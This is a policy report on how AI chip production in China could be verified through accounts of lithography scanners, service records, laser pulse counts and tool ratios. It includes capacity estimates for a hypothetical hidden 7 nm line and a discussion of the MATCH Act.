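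Customs statistics could provide another check. China publishes the number and value of the lithography machines it imports, by country of origin. The categories do not separate immersion scanners from dry ones, but the average price can help distinguish them. In 2024 an immersion scanner cost about €75 million and the average dry one about €13 million. If a province imported four Dutch machines for €300 million in one month, several were almost certainly immersion scanners. This check would miss machines imported under a false description or in pieces.

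### What ASML's records would settle

Annual sales are an imperfect measure of deliveries because they include used machines, which ASML sometimes buys back, refurbishes and resells. ASML (2026) reports sales of 38 used lithography systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025. If ASML bought a scanner from one Chinese fab and sold it to another, the sales figures would rise by one while the number of machines in China stayed the same. The effect on the immersion count is probably small, because used machines sold for about €17 million on average in 2024, which suggests that most were dry scanners.

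Under the accounting rules in ASML's annual report, recorded sales can differ from the number of machines in a country in two other ways. If a customer asks ASML to hold a finished machine for later delivery, ASML may record the sale before the scanner leaves the Netherlands. ASML also leases some machines and remains the owner under certain leases, so a scanner could be running in a Chinese fab without appearing as a sale.

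A list of serial numbers would remove all three problems. It would also answer questions that the public estimate leaves open, including the number of immersion scanners in China before 2021, the mix of models, and the split between Chinese and foreign owners. ASML could evidently provide much of this information, since it told the House committee its sales by type and who its largest Chinese customers were.

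ASML's records would be less useful for finding a machine today, because the recorded address may be years out of date unless the company's engineers have visited since.

### The check from coater tracks

A scanner is of little use without a coater track, which applies and develops the photoresist. Fabs normally join the two, and a robot passes each wafer straight from one to the other, because the resist is sensitive to delay and to traces of chemicals in the air. Nearly every immersion scanner in volume production therefore has its own track.

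Tokyo Electron makes about nine in ten of the world's tracks, so its sales provide a second count of the same production equipment, kept by a different company in a different country. For 100 immersion scanners, one would expect about 90 Tokyo Electron tracks. If the company's records showed 105, there could be some 15 scanners missing from the ledger. If they showed 70, some scanners might be in storage or attached to another company's tracks. (These numbers are invented too.)

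The national comparison is crude. Fabs also use tracks with dry scanners and in chip packaging, so Tokyo Electron would have to identify the models meant for immersion work. Some fabs keep spare tracks, and others replace a track before its scanner. The nine-in-ten figure is a world average, and Tokyo Electron's share could be lower in China, where a domestic company also sells tracks. An error of ten percentage points in that share would change the expected number of Tokyo Electron tracks for 300 scanners by 30.

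Comparing each customer's track purchases with its declared scanners would be more useful. If a company has bought 12 immersion tracks and declared 10 scanners, the verifier can ask about the other two tracks. The necessary customer records overlap well. The committee found five restricted companies on every equipment maker's list, and all five were major customers of both ASML and Tokyo Electron. With this comparison, an owner trying to hide a scanner would also have to obtain the track secretly or explain what it was for.

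### How a scanner drops out of sight

Resale is the most common way to lose track of a machine. If ASML handles the sale, its records will list both the old and new customers. If the owner sells privately through a broker, ASML may not learn of the sale until the buyer needs parts or help with installation. The seller's declaration should still show that a machine is gone, and the verifier can ask for the buyer's name and the shipping documents. Export records would help if the machine crossed a border, but tracing a sale within China would depend on Chinese paperwork.

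An intermediary can hide the real buyer from the start. The AI Futures Project describes reports that a Chinese EUV development project bought second-hand parts through networks of companies that concealed the buyer. For a complete scanner, the site acceptance test is the best record, because the engineers who run it see the building where the machine will operate, whatever name is on the order. This works only if ASML's staff install the machine, which isn't certain, because ASML's accounting policy treats installation as a separate service when the customer or a third party could do it. A delivery with no acceptance test would be a reason to ask questions.

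Moving a scanner after installation is harder than moving most factory equipment. Specialists have to take it apart, transport it without damaging the optics, and align it again at the new site. ASML sells this as a service, and its invoices would identify the machine and its new location. If the owner moves the scanner without ASML, ASML's records will still show the old address, and the best evidence of the move will be an inspector finding an empty space where the scanner used to be. A surprise visit would be better than one with a month's notice, since notice might give the fab time to bring the machine back or put a different one in its place.

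A scanner in a warehouse is a different problem, because its owner may have broken no rule. AEI argues that Chinese companies had about two years to stockpile equipment before the Netherlands tightened its controls in September 2024. A long gap between delivery and the site acceptance test, or no test at all, would be evidence of storage. If a machine ran before it was stored, the owner's maintenance and electricity records should show when it stopped. Under an agreement, owners would have to declare stored scanners along with working ones, and inspectors could seal the crates and check the seals later. Otherwise a state could stockpile equipment for a production line and install it all after the inspectors had gone.

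Dismantling is harder to confirm than any other way a scanner can leave a country's inventory. An owner may strip an old scanner for spare parts, or a company may take one apart to copy ASML's technology. The AI Futures Project cites a Reuters report that China's prototype EUV machine contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines, and that about 100 recent graduates are working on reverse-engineering components. An owner's claim that a missing scanner was dismantled could therefore be true. Baker proposes that inspectors watch machines being destroyed, which would confirm planned scrapping but not an owner's claim to have taken a machine apart years ago.

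Tracking the large components would partly solve this problem. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company, is ASML's only supplier of lenses and other critical optics, and each scanner has one main projection lens. If an owner claims to have dismantled six scanners, a verifier could ask to see six lenses and compare their serial numbers with ASML's and Zeiss's records. The owner would have to explain any missing lens, though its absence would not prove that the scanner still works. The same records would help detect scanners smuggled in as parts. AEI considers such smuggling a real risk, though it is much harder than buying a complete machine.

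Upgrades can also make a ledger misleading, even if the number of machines stays the same. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of fabs upgrading older ASML scanners through the grey market, outside ASML's authorised channels. Inspectors using a ledger that recorded only the original model could mistake such a scanner for one unsuitable for AI chips. They would need to check the machine's current parts and software as well as its nameplate.

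### Tracking devices on tools

The House committee wants the US Commerce Department to require location-tracking technology in "appropriate" chipmaking tools. Companies could then continually verify where their machines are and report the locations to the department if they suspected a violation. The committee also wants equipment makers to routinely inspect fabs to check that the fabs use the tools only for permitted chips.

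Scanners are good candidates for tracking. Even an elaborate tracking device would add little to a price of €75 million, and a working scanner should stay in the same place for years. A verifier needs only a reliable sign that the machine has moved, not continuous coordinates. Precision machine tools offer some precedent, since certain Japanese manufacturers fit them with sensors that lock a machine after someone moves it, until the manufacturer unlocks it.

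The owner of a lithography scanner would have physical access to any tracker attached to it. Satellite positioning works badly inside a large steel and concrete fab, so the tracker would probably need a wired or mobile connection. The owner could cut that connection, feed the tracker a false signal, or remove the tracker and leave it behind when the scanner moved. Tamper-resistant hardware would make this harder. But a fab can also lose a connection for innocent reasons, and a scanner in storage may have no power. If a tracker stopped reporting, inspectors would therefore have reason to visit the site but not enough evidence to accuse the owner.

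Fabs would also object, since many keep production equipment off outside networks to protect their manufacturing secrets. A Chinese fab would be especially reluctant to install a device that reports to the US government. Fabs might more readily accept a simpler device that records movement locally, behind a seal, for an inspector from an international body to read once or twice a year. This would be less intrusive but would not give quick warning of a move.

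Tracking only new scanners would also take a long time to cover much of the fleet. If China already has 300 to 400 immersion scanners and continues to import about 85 a year, tracked machines would take around four years to equal the number of untracked ones. Fitting devices to existing scanners would be quicker but would require access to every fab, and inspectors with that access could read the serial numbers on the same visit. The devices would then be most useful for detecting moves between inspections. They could not detect a fab using a scanner in its declared location to make undeclared AI chips, so what each scanner produces matters as well as where it is.

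## How much AI chip capacity a set of tools represents

If twelve scanners are missing from a country's accounts, a verifier will want to know how many AI chips they could make. Immersion scanners are the most expensive machines on a 7 nm line, so fabs try not to own more than they can keep busy. A short calculation converts the number of scanners into the number of wafers they can process.

### From scanners to wafers

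A scanner can make a limited number of exposures in a year, and every 7 nm wafer uses up some of them. A set of immersion scanners can therefore support this many wafers:

wafers per year = scanners × wafers per hour × hours in a year × share of time in productive use ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

The speed in this formula counts single passes, so a scanner that runs at 275 wafers an hour prints one layer on each of 275 wafers in that time. Running nonstop for the 8,760 hours in a year, it would make about 2.4 million exposures. If it spends only 60 percent of that time printing wafers the fab intends to sell, the total falls to about 1.45 million. If each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, one scanner supports about 36,000 wafers a year, or 3,000 a month.

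The speed is the manufacturer's rating. The American Enterprise Institute gives a range of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for the scanners China mostly bought in 2024, and also calculates a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year. Fabs may run their machines more slowly, because fine patterns often need a higher dose (more light per exposure), and the scanner must then move each wafer under the lens more slowly. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) assumed that SMIC uses twice the dose behind ASML's rating of 330 wafers an hour, so they estimated 165 wafers an hour for each machine.

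### Exposures per wafer and idle time

The number of exposures is harder to estimate because SMIC does not publish its process. Patel and colleagues count more than 60 layers of lithography at 7 nm, about 40 of them critical. AEI counts more than 80 lithography steps and says that the fab must expose each of the dozen or so most critical layers two or four times, or roughly 24 to 48 immersion exposures for those layers alone. The two totals may differ because the sources count repeated exposures differently. Only immersion exposures belong in the formula, since older dry scanners can print the coarser layers.

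SemiWiki, a chip industry website, has a more detailed estimate based on images of SMIC's opened chips. It puts the two lowest wiring layers at four exposures each and the next two at three each, or 14 in all. The holes that connect one wiring layer to the next can need a similar number, which would bring the total to as many as 28. The transistors and their contacts need further exposures. By this estimate, SMIC's newer N+3 process adds at most one exposure to the lowest wiring layer, so the same formula should work for both processes.

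Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a published comparison in which a 7 nm process without EUV needs about 19 masks for spacer-based multipatterning (the version that leaves thin lines on the sides of coarser ones) from the first layers up to the second wiring layer. A comparable process with EUV needs about 10. Including the remaining wiring layers and the holes between them would raise the count without EUV to at least the thirties. A reasonable central estimate is 40, and the true number is more likely to be above that than below it.

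The 60 percent share of time in productive use is an assumption, because chipmakers do not publish the real figure. A scanner loses time to maintenance, calibration, test wafers, stripping and reprinting faulty wafers, and waiting for other tools to deliver work. A large, mature fab can keep these losses lower than a small, new one. A hidden line would probably be small and new, so 60 percent may be too high for it.

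One published case provides a check on the figure of 3,000 wafers a month per scanner. Patel and colleagues heard that SMIC's first 7 nm fab would have 15 immersion scanners, and thought it could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month, or 2,000 per scanner. At their assumed 165 wafers an hour and 60 exposures per wafer, the scanners would have to run almost nonstop. If only the 40 critical layers need immersion scanners, the same output requires about 66 percent use. They also mention a rumour of 50,000 wafers a month, or about 3,300 per scanner. The figure of 3,000 is within this range but towards the top, and both ends are forecasts, not measured output.

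| Case | Wafers an hour | Productive use | Exposures per wafer | Wafers a month per scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 275 | 60% | 40 | 3,000 |
| Slower printing | 165 | 60% | 40 | 1,800 |
| More exposures | 275 | 60% | 60 | 2,000 |
| More idle time | 275 | 40% | 40 | 2,000 |
| Less idle time | 275 | 80% | 40 | 4,000 |
| Fewer exposures | 275 | 60% | 30 | 4,000 |
| All inputs unfavourable | 165 | 40% | 60 | 800 |
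| All inputs favourable | 330 | 80% | 30 | 6,400 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of eight, but it is unlikely that every input is wrong in the same direction, so 2,000 to 4,000 wafers a month per scanner is a reasonable working range. A verifier with access to a fab's production logs could replace most of these assumptions with data.

AEI applied similar reasoning to the roughly 90 immersion scanners that China bought in 2024, and estimated that they could sustain "several million" wafer starts at the 7 nm level, apparently per year. The base case gives about 3.3 million for the same scanners. AEI does not show its calculation, but 90 machines at its theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes each, with 80 steps per wafer, would give 2.7 million. That figure assumes no idle time and puts every step on an immersion scanner, two errors that roughly cancel out. The agreement supports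 the base case only modestly, because both estimates start from the same ceiling.

Both describe what the machines could produce if all of them worked on 7 nm wafers, and most do not. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. A Nikkei report, summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), puts the whole country's production at these nodes below 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The 20,000 figure may be actual output and the 45,000 figure installed capacity. In the base case, 45,000 wafers a month would occupy 15 scanners, and 100,000 would occupy 33, which is about a tenth of the immersion scanners probably in China. The number of scanners is therefore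 unlikely to limit China's output of AI chips today.

### A reference line of 5,000 wafers a month

To assess whether supplier records could reveal an undeclared production line, this report uses an imaginary one that starts 5,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, called the reference line. Its capacity would be a ninth of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, on the estimate above. The Chinese chipmaker Huali plans to start at a similar size, with an initial 7 nm capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026).

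The reference line processes 60,000 wafers a year, which takes 2.4 million immersion exposures. In the base case, this requires the capacity of 1.7 scanners, so the line needs two. It would need three with slower printing, more exposures or more idle time, and seven if every input were unfavourable. One scanner would be enough only in the most favourable case.

Two immersion scanners are the minimum, but a competent owner would want more. Three or four would be more practical, though that number is a judgement and not a calculation. A line with two scanners loses half its output when one breaks down, and a hidden line might have to wait longer than usual for parts. Each lens also distorts the image slightly differently, so fabs often send a wafer back to the same scanner for the layers that must line up most closely, which makes it harder to share the work evenly.

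The line would also need dry scanners. If a wafer takes 80 exposures and 40 of them are immersion, the other 40 would require about two dry scanners of similar speed. One would be enough at the lower count of 60 layers. Patel and colleagues (2023) note that older immersion scanners, including Nikon's, can handle some of the layers. A hidden line could therefore combine one or two modern scanners with several that a verifier might dismiss as obsolete, which is a reason to keep every immersion scanner in the tool ledger, regardless of age.

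Two machines are less than one percent of a fleet of 300 to 400. An estimate from sales figures can easily be wrong by ten or more machines, so it could not reveal the reference line. A list of serial numbers could be used to detect the line if it accounted correctly for every machine.

### From wafers to AI processors

The research group Epoch AI reports that Huawei's current AI processor, the Ascend 950, contains two logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for about 143 such dies, after allowing for those that the edge cuts off. How many of them work depends on the density of defects, and a common approximation is:

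share of working dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, 57 percent of the dies work, enough for about 41 processors per wafer. The reference line would then make about 2.4 million processors a year, before any packaging losses. At a yield of 20 percent, it would make about 14 per wafer and 860,000 a year.

Neither yield is well established. The defect density of 0.14 is hearsay from sources in China that Patel and colleagues passed on in 2023, and AEI's figure of 20 percent is a low estimate for SMIC's 5 nm process, not its 7 nm one. Epoch AI uses a value in between to illustrate how yield falls with die size, assuming that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, about 35 percent of the Ascend 950's dies would work, and the reference line would make about 1.5 million processors a year.

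Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total Ascend production in 2026 is also 1.5 million. A line with two to four scanners could therefore match the output of China's leading AI chip designer, or reach more than half of it even at 20 percent yield. The comparison is loose, because Epoch AI's total includes about 430,000 units of an older model, the 910C, which has two dies of about 665 square millimetres. Large dies waste more of a wafer and are more likely to contain a defect, so at 0.14 defects per square centimetre the reference line would make only about 950,000 910Cs a year. A limit on wafer starts is therefore easier to check than a limit on chips, because a new design can more than double the number of processors per wafer without any change on the factory floor.

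A memory shortage might stop the line from delivering that many finished processors. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, and estimates that Chinese suppliers can provide enough for only about 240,000 Ascend 950s in 2026. Half of the year's units use slower memory instead. An owner with a hidden logic line would have to find memory for millions of processors, perhaps from a second hidden source. But the owner could store the dies until memory became available, so a shortage might only delay their use. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, Huawei did something similar with more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC made for it, drawing on them through 2024 and 2025.

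### Etch and deposition tools

The simplest multipatterning uses two masks and two etches for one layer, so it adds printing and etching equally. Spacer-based multipatterning adds more etching and deposition than printing. In SemiWiki's reconstruction of SMIC's lowest wiring layer, for example, forming the thin lines takes one exposure, one extra deposition and three etching or removal steps. Three more exposures, each with its own etch, mark where the lines must break into separate wires. A final etch transfers the result into the material below.

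By a rough count, that is four exposures, one extra deposition and seven etching or removal steps. A 28 nm process can make the equivalent layer with one exposure and one main etch. SemiWiki also argues that when a fab repeats the spacer step to get four lines from one, the hard part is controlling film thickness and the repeated etching, not the first exposure. A 7 nm line therefore needs very precise deposition tools, many of which deposit film one atomic layer at a time. These tools may be more revealing than the total tool count.

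Chipmakers do not publish how many etch tools they run for each scanner, so the next table illustrates how the mix might differ between two lines that each start 5,000 wafers a month. The exposure counts for 7 nm follow the sources above. All other values are assumed, including 20 wafers an hour per etch chamber, four chambers per tool and the same 60 percent productive use.

| | 28 nm line | 7 nm line |
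|---|---|---|
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 10 | 40 |
| All exposures per wafer | 45 | 80 |
| Etch passes per wafer | 50 | 130 |
| Immersion scanners needed | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Etch tools needed | 7 | 19 |
| Etch passes per exposure | 1.1 | 1.6 |

For the same number of wafers, the 7 nm line needs nearly three times as many etch tools as the 28 nm line. It also needs more etching per exposure when the count includes dry scanners. Comparing etch tools with immersion scanners alone could mislead a verifier, because the 28 nm line prints most of its layers on dry scanners but still has to etch them. In this example, the 28 nm line has about 17 etch tools per immersion scanner, compared with 11 for the 7 nm line.

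The most useful comparison is probably between a fab's tools and its declared output. A fab that declares 20,000 wafers a month at 28 nm should need about 29 etch tools on these assumptions. If inspectors count 60, the fab may be planning to expand or running a more demanding process than it has declared. The surplus is a reason to look at the fab's spacer deposition tools and records.

This check works much better inside a known fab than across a country. Etch and deposition tools cost only a few million dollars each, large fabs own hundreds of them, and a verifier would have to combine the records of many makers. A tool is usually a frame with several chambers around it, and a fab can add or exchange chambers later, so two tools with similar nameplates may do quite different work. For a country with 3,000 etch tools, a one percent error in the ledger is 30 tools, more than the reference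 line would need.

The mix of tools can help distinguish a 7 nm line from a 28 nm one, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a 7 nm line from a DRAM line, because memory makers use the same techniques. Tom's Hardware notes that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, uses immersion multipatterning because it has no EUV scanners, and expects it to reach about 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026. The tools for the reference line would be hard to spot among purchases on that scale. Other ordinary uses also hide the signature. Flash memory makers buy many etch tools to cut deep holes through stacked layers, and Epoch AI's list of equipment for stacking finished dies includes etch and deposition tools from the same suppliers.

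A buyer can also give a false purpose. Patel and colleagues (2023) wrote that most of the etch, deposition, cleaning and measurement tools for 7 nm could plausibly serve a 28 nm line, and that SMIC was buying them for "28nm" and using them for 7 nm. They provided no documents to support this. If they are right, the equipment makers' records listed the correct tools and customer but the wrong use.

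### When the tools are all declared

The main objection to tool accounting as a whole also concerns false purposes. A verifier with a complete ledger can tell whether tools are missing, but not whether a fab is using its tools for their declared purpose. If a fab declared as a maker of 28 nm chips used its scanners to make AI chips, the accounts would still balance.

The latent capacity of such a fab is the number of AI chips it could make if its owner switched it over. China's latent capacity could be much larger than the capacity of any plausible hidden line. In the base case, 300 immersion scanners could support 900,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, 180 times as many as the reference line. This is an upper limit based on the scanners alone. To reach it, a country would need far more etch and deposition tools, trained staff and masks, and would have to stop making most of its memory and ordinary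 chips.

The NXT:1980i is the clearest case of a scanner with two uses. According to Patel and colleagues (2023), TSMC used the original model to expand its 7 nm production to more than 100,000 wafers a month, and Intel used the same series for its own 7 nm-class process. Export rules nevertheless treat it as less advanced. According to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, the rules bar sales of such scanners only to certain named Chinese companies and leave most others free to buy them. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found more generally that equipment makers kept selling China large quantities of highly capable chipmaking tools that nobody had labelled "advanced".

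Huali is the contract chipmaking arm of Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker. Its most advanced plant, Fab 6 in Shanghai, makes 22 and 28 nm chips. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process there. Dawn's account of the report cites four people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the Chinese chip designer Biren was already using the line to make prototypes. Research began in 2025 with help from Chinese equipment suppliers, including the Huawei-linked SiCarrier. If Huali meets its target for the end of 2026, it will have gone from research to a small production line in about two years.

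A ledger of scanners might have shown nothing unusual during that time, because Fab 6 is a known building with a known owner and an ordinary reason to own immersion scanners. Reuters could not determine how Huali had achieved the process or which major equipment suppliers were involved, so it is unclear whether purchases of other tools would have revealed the work. The news came from people who knew of it. In May DIGITIMES reported that the US Commerce Department had sent several major equipment makers letters aimed at Hua Hong's 7 nm work. Huali may be some way from volume production, since the trade press still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry in August.

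If a 28 nm wafer needs 10 immersion exposures and a 7 nm wafer needs 40, each 7 nm wafer takes as much scanner time as four 28 nm wafers. To make 5,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, a fab would have to make 20,000 fewer at 28 nm or own scanners it did not otherwise need. A verifier could look for either, using the formula in reverse to calculate how many scanners the declared production requires. A fab that declares 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm needs about four immersion scanners. If it has ten, the other six could support about 18,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, and the owner should be able to explain what they are for. The explanation may well be innocent, because fabs buy tools ahead of an expansion or new export controls, and run below capacity when orders are weak.

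### Upgrades to scanners already in place

The capacity of a declared scanner can also grow after delivery. On 19 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs making advanced phone and AI chips had improved their older ASML machines, notably the NXT:1980i. An extract in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* lists parts the fabs had obtained on the secondary market, including lenses, sensors and an improved stage, the platform that carries the wafer under the lens. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds that some of the parts came from dismantled machines outside China, and that independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, did the work.

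The main aim was better overlay, which is how precisely each layer lines up with the ones below it. Tom's Hardware reports an overlay of 2.5 nm for ASML's current flagship immersion machines. Small errors matter more with multipatterning, because several exposures have to fit together within one layer and each can add error.

ASML itself can do little of this work in China. MEXC's *China bypasses chip export restrictions using retrofitted ASML equipment* (2025) reports that the Dutch government bars ASML from offering upgrades that improve precision or speed by more than one percent. The exact threshold needs a better source, because MEXC is a cryptocurrency exchange that reposted a summary of the Financial Times story, and it wrongly describes the NXT:1980i as no longer available for sale to China. If the rule is roughly right, any large improvement to a scanner in China would come from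 someone other than ASML and might not appear in ASML's records.

An upgrade could add capacity in two ways. A better stage can move wafers faster. If a fab raised ten scanners from 275 to 330 wafers an hour, it would gain the capacity of two more scanners, the minimum the reference line needs, without any new serial numbers. These speeds are only an example, since the public accounts do not give measured gains or say how many machines the fabs upgraded. Better overlay spoils fewer chips, so the fab gets more processors from the same declared wafer starts. In the earlier calculation, raising yield from 20 to 35 percent would add about 650,000 processors a year, though poor overlay is only one cause of low yields.

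Recording every part would give a verifier limited help. Fabs have to replace worn parts anyway, and Tom's Hardware points out that it is technically and legally difficult to tell a like-for-like replacement from an upgrade, particularly when a third party does the work. Inspectors could test the machine more directly by watching a scanner print a batch of test wafers, timing it, and measuring how well the layers line up. They could then enter the measured speed and precision in the ledger instead of the maker's rating. The owner could run the scanner below its best during a test, so inspectors would also want to compare the results with its past production data.

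### What counts as able to make AI chips

The agreement's wording determines how much latent capacity states can leave undeclared. If it covers only lines that currently make 7 nm chips, a state need not declare a 28 nm fab with ten suitable scanners until the fab switches to 7 nm. The state would have to declare that fab from the start if the agreement covered every line whose tools could make 7 nm chips.

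AEI proposes a similar approach for export controls, in which regulators would judge lithography machines by measurable properties such as wavelength, lens aperture, overlay and immersion capability, and disregard the buyer's declared use. The simplest rule for a declaration would cover any line with access to an immersion scanner. That rule would be easy to check, hard to dispute and independent of node names. It would also bring in most of the world's modern memory fabs and many plants that make chips for cars and phones, whose owners have never made an AI chip and would object to inspections. A narrower rule could exempt lines that lack the precise deposition and etch tools needed for 7 nm, but a fab could buy those tools later, and they are much harder to count than scanners.

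## What equipment makers' service records can show

A rule covering every immersion scanner would require a verifier to track 300 to 400 machines in China. Service records can give a more recent address than sales records, because a scanner needs servicing for as long as it runs and whoever services it has to know where it is. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) says that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML often does this work on site in China. If ASML did all of it, its engineers would make 600 to 800 maintenance visits to Chinese fabs a year.

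### What a service job leaves on record

A scanner's service history begins with installation and the site acceptance test. It then covers planned maintenance, repairs, spare parts, software updates and sometimes a move to another building. Each job normally produces a work order with the serial number, the site, the date and the parts fitted.

| Record | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
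| Installation or relocation job | The machine's building on a given date | The owner may hire someone else for the next move |
| Engineer's visit | That the machine was there that day, and its condition | The machine may move afterwards |
| Parts order | That someone wants the part, and a delivery address | The part may go into storage or another machine |
| Software licence or update | Which functions the machine has | The owner may copy or bypass the software |
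| Remote diagnostics | That the machine is on, and often its workload | The link works only while the fab allows it |
| Light source's pulse count | How much the scanner has printed | It does not show what kind of chip |

ASML's public documents describe the data it collects on people in more detail than the data it collects on machines. ASML's *Privacy Notice for Business Partners and Visitors* lists internet addresses, login times and the types of files exchanged among the data the company logs about activity on its network and equipment. An earlier version, from 2022, also lists users' geographical location, which ASML may check before giving access to export-controlled material. So if a fab's technician opens an ASML repair manual online, ASML may learn when and roughly where. Such a record is a useful lead, but it contains no data from the scanner itself.

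European law could make more information available about the machines' own logs. According to the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets' *Data sharing guidelines*, the EU's Data Act requires the seller of a connected product to tell the buyer, before the sale, what type of data the product generates, where it stores the data and for how long. If the Act applies to scanners, as its broad wording suggests, a fab in Ireland or Germany should receive this information about the same models that run in China. However, sellers owe this duty to buyers, and it gives a verifier no right to the data.

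How long an owner can keep those logs from ASML depends mostly on who maintains the machine. A fab can leave a scanner off ASML's network, so that the logs stay on the machine until an engineer reads them. If ASML visits twice a year, the delay is about six months. An owner who never calls ASML can withhold the logs for as long as the scanner runs.

### Present, running, or running hard

A verifier could try to learn from these records whether a scanner is at a certain place, whether it is running, and how heavily it is used. Evidence that a scanner is present is often poor evidence that it is running, and evidence that it is running is often poor evidence of how heavily it is used.

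Service records can most easily establish that a machine is present at a site, because an engineer who has worked on it and read its serial number is about as good a witness as a verifier could hope for. In June 2026, the US government and ASML disagreed over whether an EUV scanner was in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed one could be operating there, which ASML denied. Recent work orders placing every EUV scanner the company has ever sold outside China would be a much stronger answer than a denial. Even those would not rule out a machine built from salvaged parts, which would have no service history.

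A service visit doesn't prove that a scanner is in use, because fabs keep idle scanners powered and maintained so that they are ready when demand picks up. Repeated orders for parts that wear only in use are better evidence, as are the machine's logs, if the service engineer is allowed to read them.

### Counting pulses of light

The best measure of how heavily a scanner is used comes from its light source, a laser beside or below the machine. A high-voltage discharge between two electrodes in a metal chamber filled with argon, fluorine and neon makes the gas emit a very short pulse of 193 nm light. The laser does this about 6,000 times a second while the scanner is printing, and each discharge wears the electrodes slightly. After some tens of billions of pulses, the light becomes unstable and the fab has to replace the chamber. Sources for immersion scanners have two chambers, one to make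 a weak but very pure pulse and another to amplify it.

The laser keeps a count of its pulses, which a verifier could convert into exposures:

exposures = pulses fired ÷ (pulses per field × fields per wafer)

A scanner takes roughly a twentieth of a second to sweep one field, which is about 300 pulses, and a wafer has about 96 fields. One exposure then uses about 29,000 pulses. The scanner in the earlier base case, with 1.45 million exposures a year, would fire about 42 billion. If a chamber lasts 40 billion pulses, the scanner needs a new pair about once a year. The reference line, with 2.4 million exposures, would fire 69 billion pulses and wear out 1.7 pairs. (These are round engineering values chosen for illustration, not a manufacturer's figures.)

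Counting laser pulses removes one of the weakest assumptions in the capacity calculation, that tools are in productive use 60 percent of the time, because the count measures use directly. It adds a different uncertainty, because a fab that doubles the dose may need twice as many pulses per field, and the same count would then mean half as many exposures. Lasers also fire during calibration and tests. Because fabs keep the dose secret, an estimate from pulses alone could be wrong by a factor of two. It also cannot distinguish nodes, because 1.45 million exposures could be 36,000 wafers at 7 nm or 145,000 at 28 nm.

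Parts purchases give a rougher version of the same measure, without access to the machine. Suppose a fab declares ten scanners, and their counters rise by 400 billion pulses in a year, enough to wear out ten pairs of chambers. If the fab bought twelve pairs, the other two could support 2.8 million exposures elsewhere, slightly more than the reference line needs. The extra pairs could equally be in storage or have replaced chambers that failed early, and inspectors could ask to see them.

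Cymer, a California company owned by ASML, and Gigaphoton, in Japan, make nearly all of these lasers. Cymer has long offered contracts under which fabs pay by the pulse, so invoices already record the pulse count for some scanners. AEI mentions Cymer because its American technology could give the US government legal power over Dutch machines. The same American connection could also give the government a way to obtain the pulse records.

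### How much Chinese fabs depend on the makers

Service records are of little use if fabs can maintain their own scanners. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that fabs rely on the equipment makers for maintenance, and concludes that without a continuing relationship fabs could not keep their lines "commercially competitive". But that conclusion is about companies that have to sell chips at a profit, and a state running a hidden line might tolerate slow machines and spoiled wafers for years.

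ASML's accounts show how large its servicing business is but not how much fabs in China need it. The company earned about €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, from servicing and upgrading machines already in use, but that figure is worldwide and includes EUV scanners. ASML also announced in its annual report for 2024 that it would open a centre in Beijing to repair and reuse parts, which suggests steady demand. Customs data would miss parts that fabs in China send there for repair, because those parts never cross a border, so a verifier would instead ask for the centre's log of incoming parts.

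AEI's six-month figure is the most specific evidence of dependence, but it is an average maintenance interval, not a limit. A scanner that misses its maintenance keeps running past the due date, but it drifts and aligns layers less accurately, which would hurt a 7 nm line sooner than a 28 nm one.

Chipmakers also depend on equipment makers for software. AEI describes a December 2024 US rule that restricted licences for software that can unlock settings useful for multipatterning on deep ultraviolet tools. It adds that Chinese engineers have reportedly kept building their own tools for making 7 nm chips on the older ASML machines. If so, ASML's list of software licences could understate what those machines can do.

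### The MATCH Act

Some American lawmakers want to use this dependence to stop the machines. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in the House on 2 April 2026 as H.R. 8170, would restrict both sales and servicing of immersion scanners in China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States extended its rules to their companies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* treats the clause on servicing existing equipment as the critical one.

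The sponsors' summaries differ on how far that clause goes. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says that the bill prohibits selling or servicing "chokepoint" tools anywhere in a country of concern. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Representative Baumgartner, describes a countrywide ban on sales but mentions a servicing ban only for fabs run by five companies (CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC). The narrower ban could be more awkward for a verifier, because ASML would keep visiting fabs that make car chips but lose access to fabs run by the companies most likely to make AI processors.

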